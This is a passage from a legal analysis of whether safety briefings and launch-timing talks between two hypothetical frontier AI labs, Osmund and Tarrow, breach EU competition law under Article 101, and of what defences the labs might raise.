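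The labs could not rely on political support. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reported that von der Leyen has backed their calls to slow down, but under paragraph 372 encouragement does not suspend Article 101. It would be different if the Commission used its powers under the AI Act to require each lab to hold back a dangerous model. Each lab would then be obeying the law, although the two could still infringe Article 101 by agreeing to wait longer than required.

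Tarrow's head of safety cannot argue that he only listened, because he gave an assurance of his own. He should withdraw that assurance quickly, state that Tarrow will decide its launch date alone, and have Tarrow's lawyers consider applying for immunity before Osmund does. If the Commission treated the call as an agreement to limit output, it would add the entry fee to any fine, so even a launch delay of a few weeks could be expensive.

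### The labs' best defence

Osmund and Tarrow would tell a court that they were trying to prevent a disaster, that they never discussed prices, and that authorities have almost no experience of safety briefings between AI labs. Courts must interpret the by-object category strictly, so on this argument an authority should have to study the effects of such a new practice before condemning it.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure may push labs to neglect safety, and that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe. He worries that fear of antitrust law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Felstead writes about US law, but the same fear can arise in Europe. An overcautious lawyer at Osmund might block Briefing A because it sounded like Briefing B, and Tarrow's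 agents would then escape through a hole Osmund already knew how to close.

After *T-Mobile* and the car emissions decision, the argument about prices is the weakest part of the defence. The delayed price cut in Briefing C shows how a launch date can affect what customers pay.

The argument that authorities lack experience is stronger, but it does not cover everything the labs might share. The Portuguese banks lost even without an exact precedent, but authorities knew well what happens when competitors disclose future prices. Authorities also have experience with disclosures of future capacity and strategy, which resemble a launch date or a promise to hold back a product. They have very little experience with exchanges of dangerous-capability test results, so a court could reasonably hold that an authority must examine the effects of Briefing B. Novelty might also reduce a fine, as it did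 for the car makers.

A safety aim helps the labs if the information they share serves that aim. In one European Commission example, an association of medicine makers collects data on stocks, demand and capacity to prevent shortages. A consultant combines the data, and the companies receive only what they need. The Commission considers that this exchange has a pro-competitive purpose and is not, in principle, a restriction by object, although the data are commercially sensitive. The same reasoning fully supports Briefing A, and it would support Briefing B if an evaluator removed the names and scores. It gives little support to Briefing C, because Tarrow can repair its systems without knowing what Osmund will launch in March. If the labs in Briefing D have agreed to hold back their products, their agreement is a restriction by object despite the safety aim, and they would have to rely on an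 exemption.

The labs and the regulators may also disagree about whether competition makes AI more dangerous. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to prevent a race to the bottom. Perlman (2026) reports the opposing view in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Both views can be right about different risks. A customer who distrusts Osmund's model can switch to Tarrow's, which gives Osmund a reason to make its product reliable. But switching does not protect a hospital from an attack by someone else's agents, so the hospital's choice of supplier gives no lab a reason to prevent that attack.

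A court could classify a call about a launch in March without settling this disagreement. The disagreement would matter much more if the labs sought an exemption for a delay, because they would have to prove that competition was causing the danger and that waiting together would reduce it. If Osmund's internal papers from October showed that its engineers had asked for eight more weeks of tests and that managers had refused because Tarrow might launch first, those papers would be much better evidence than a general warning about a race.
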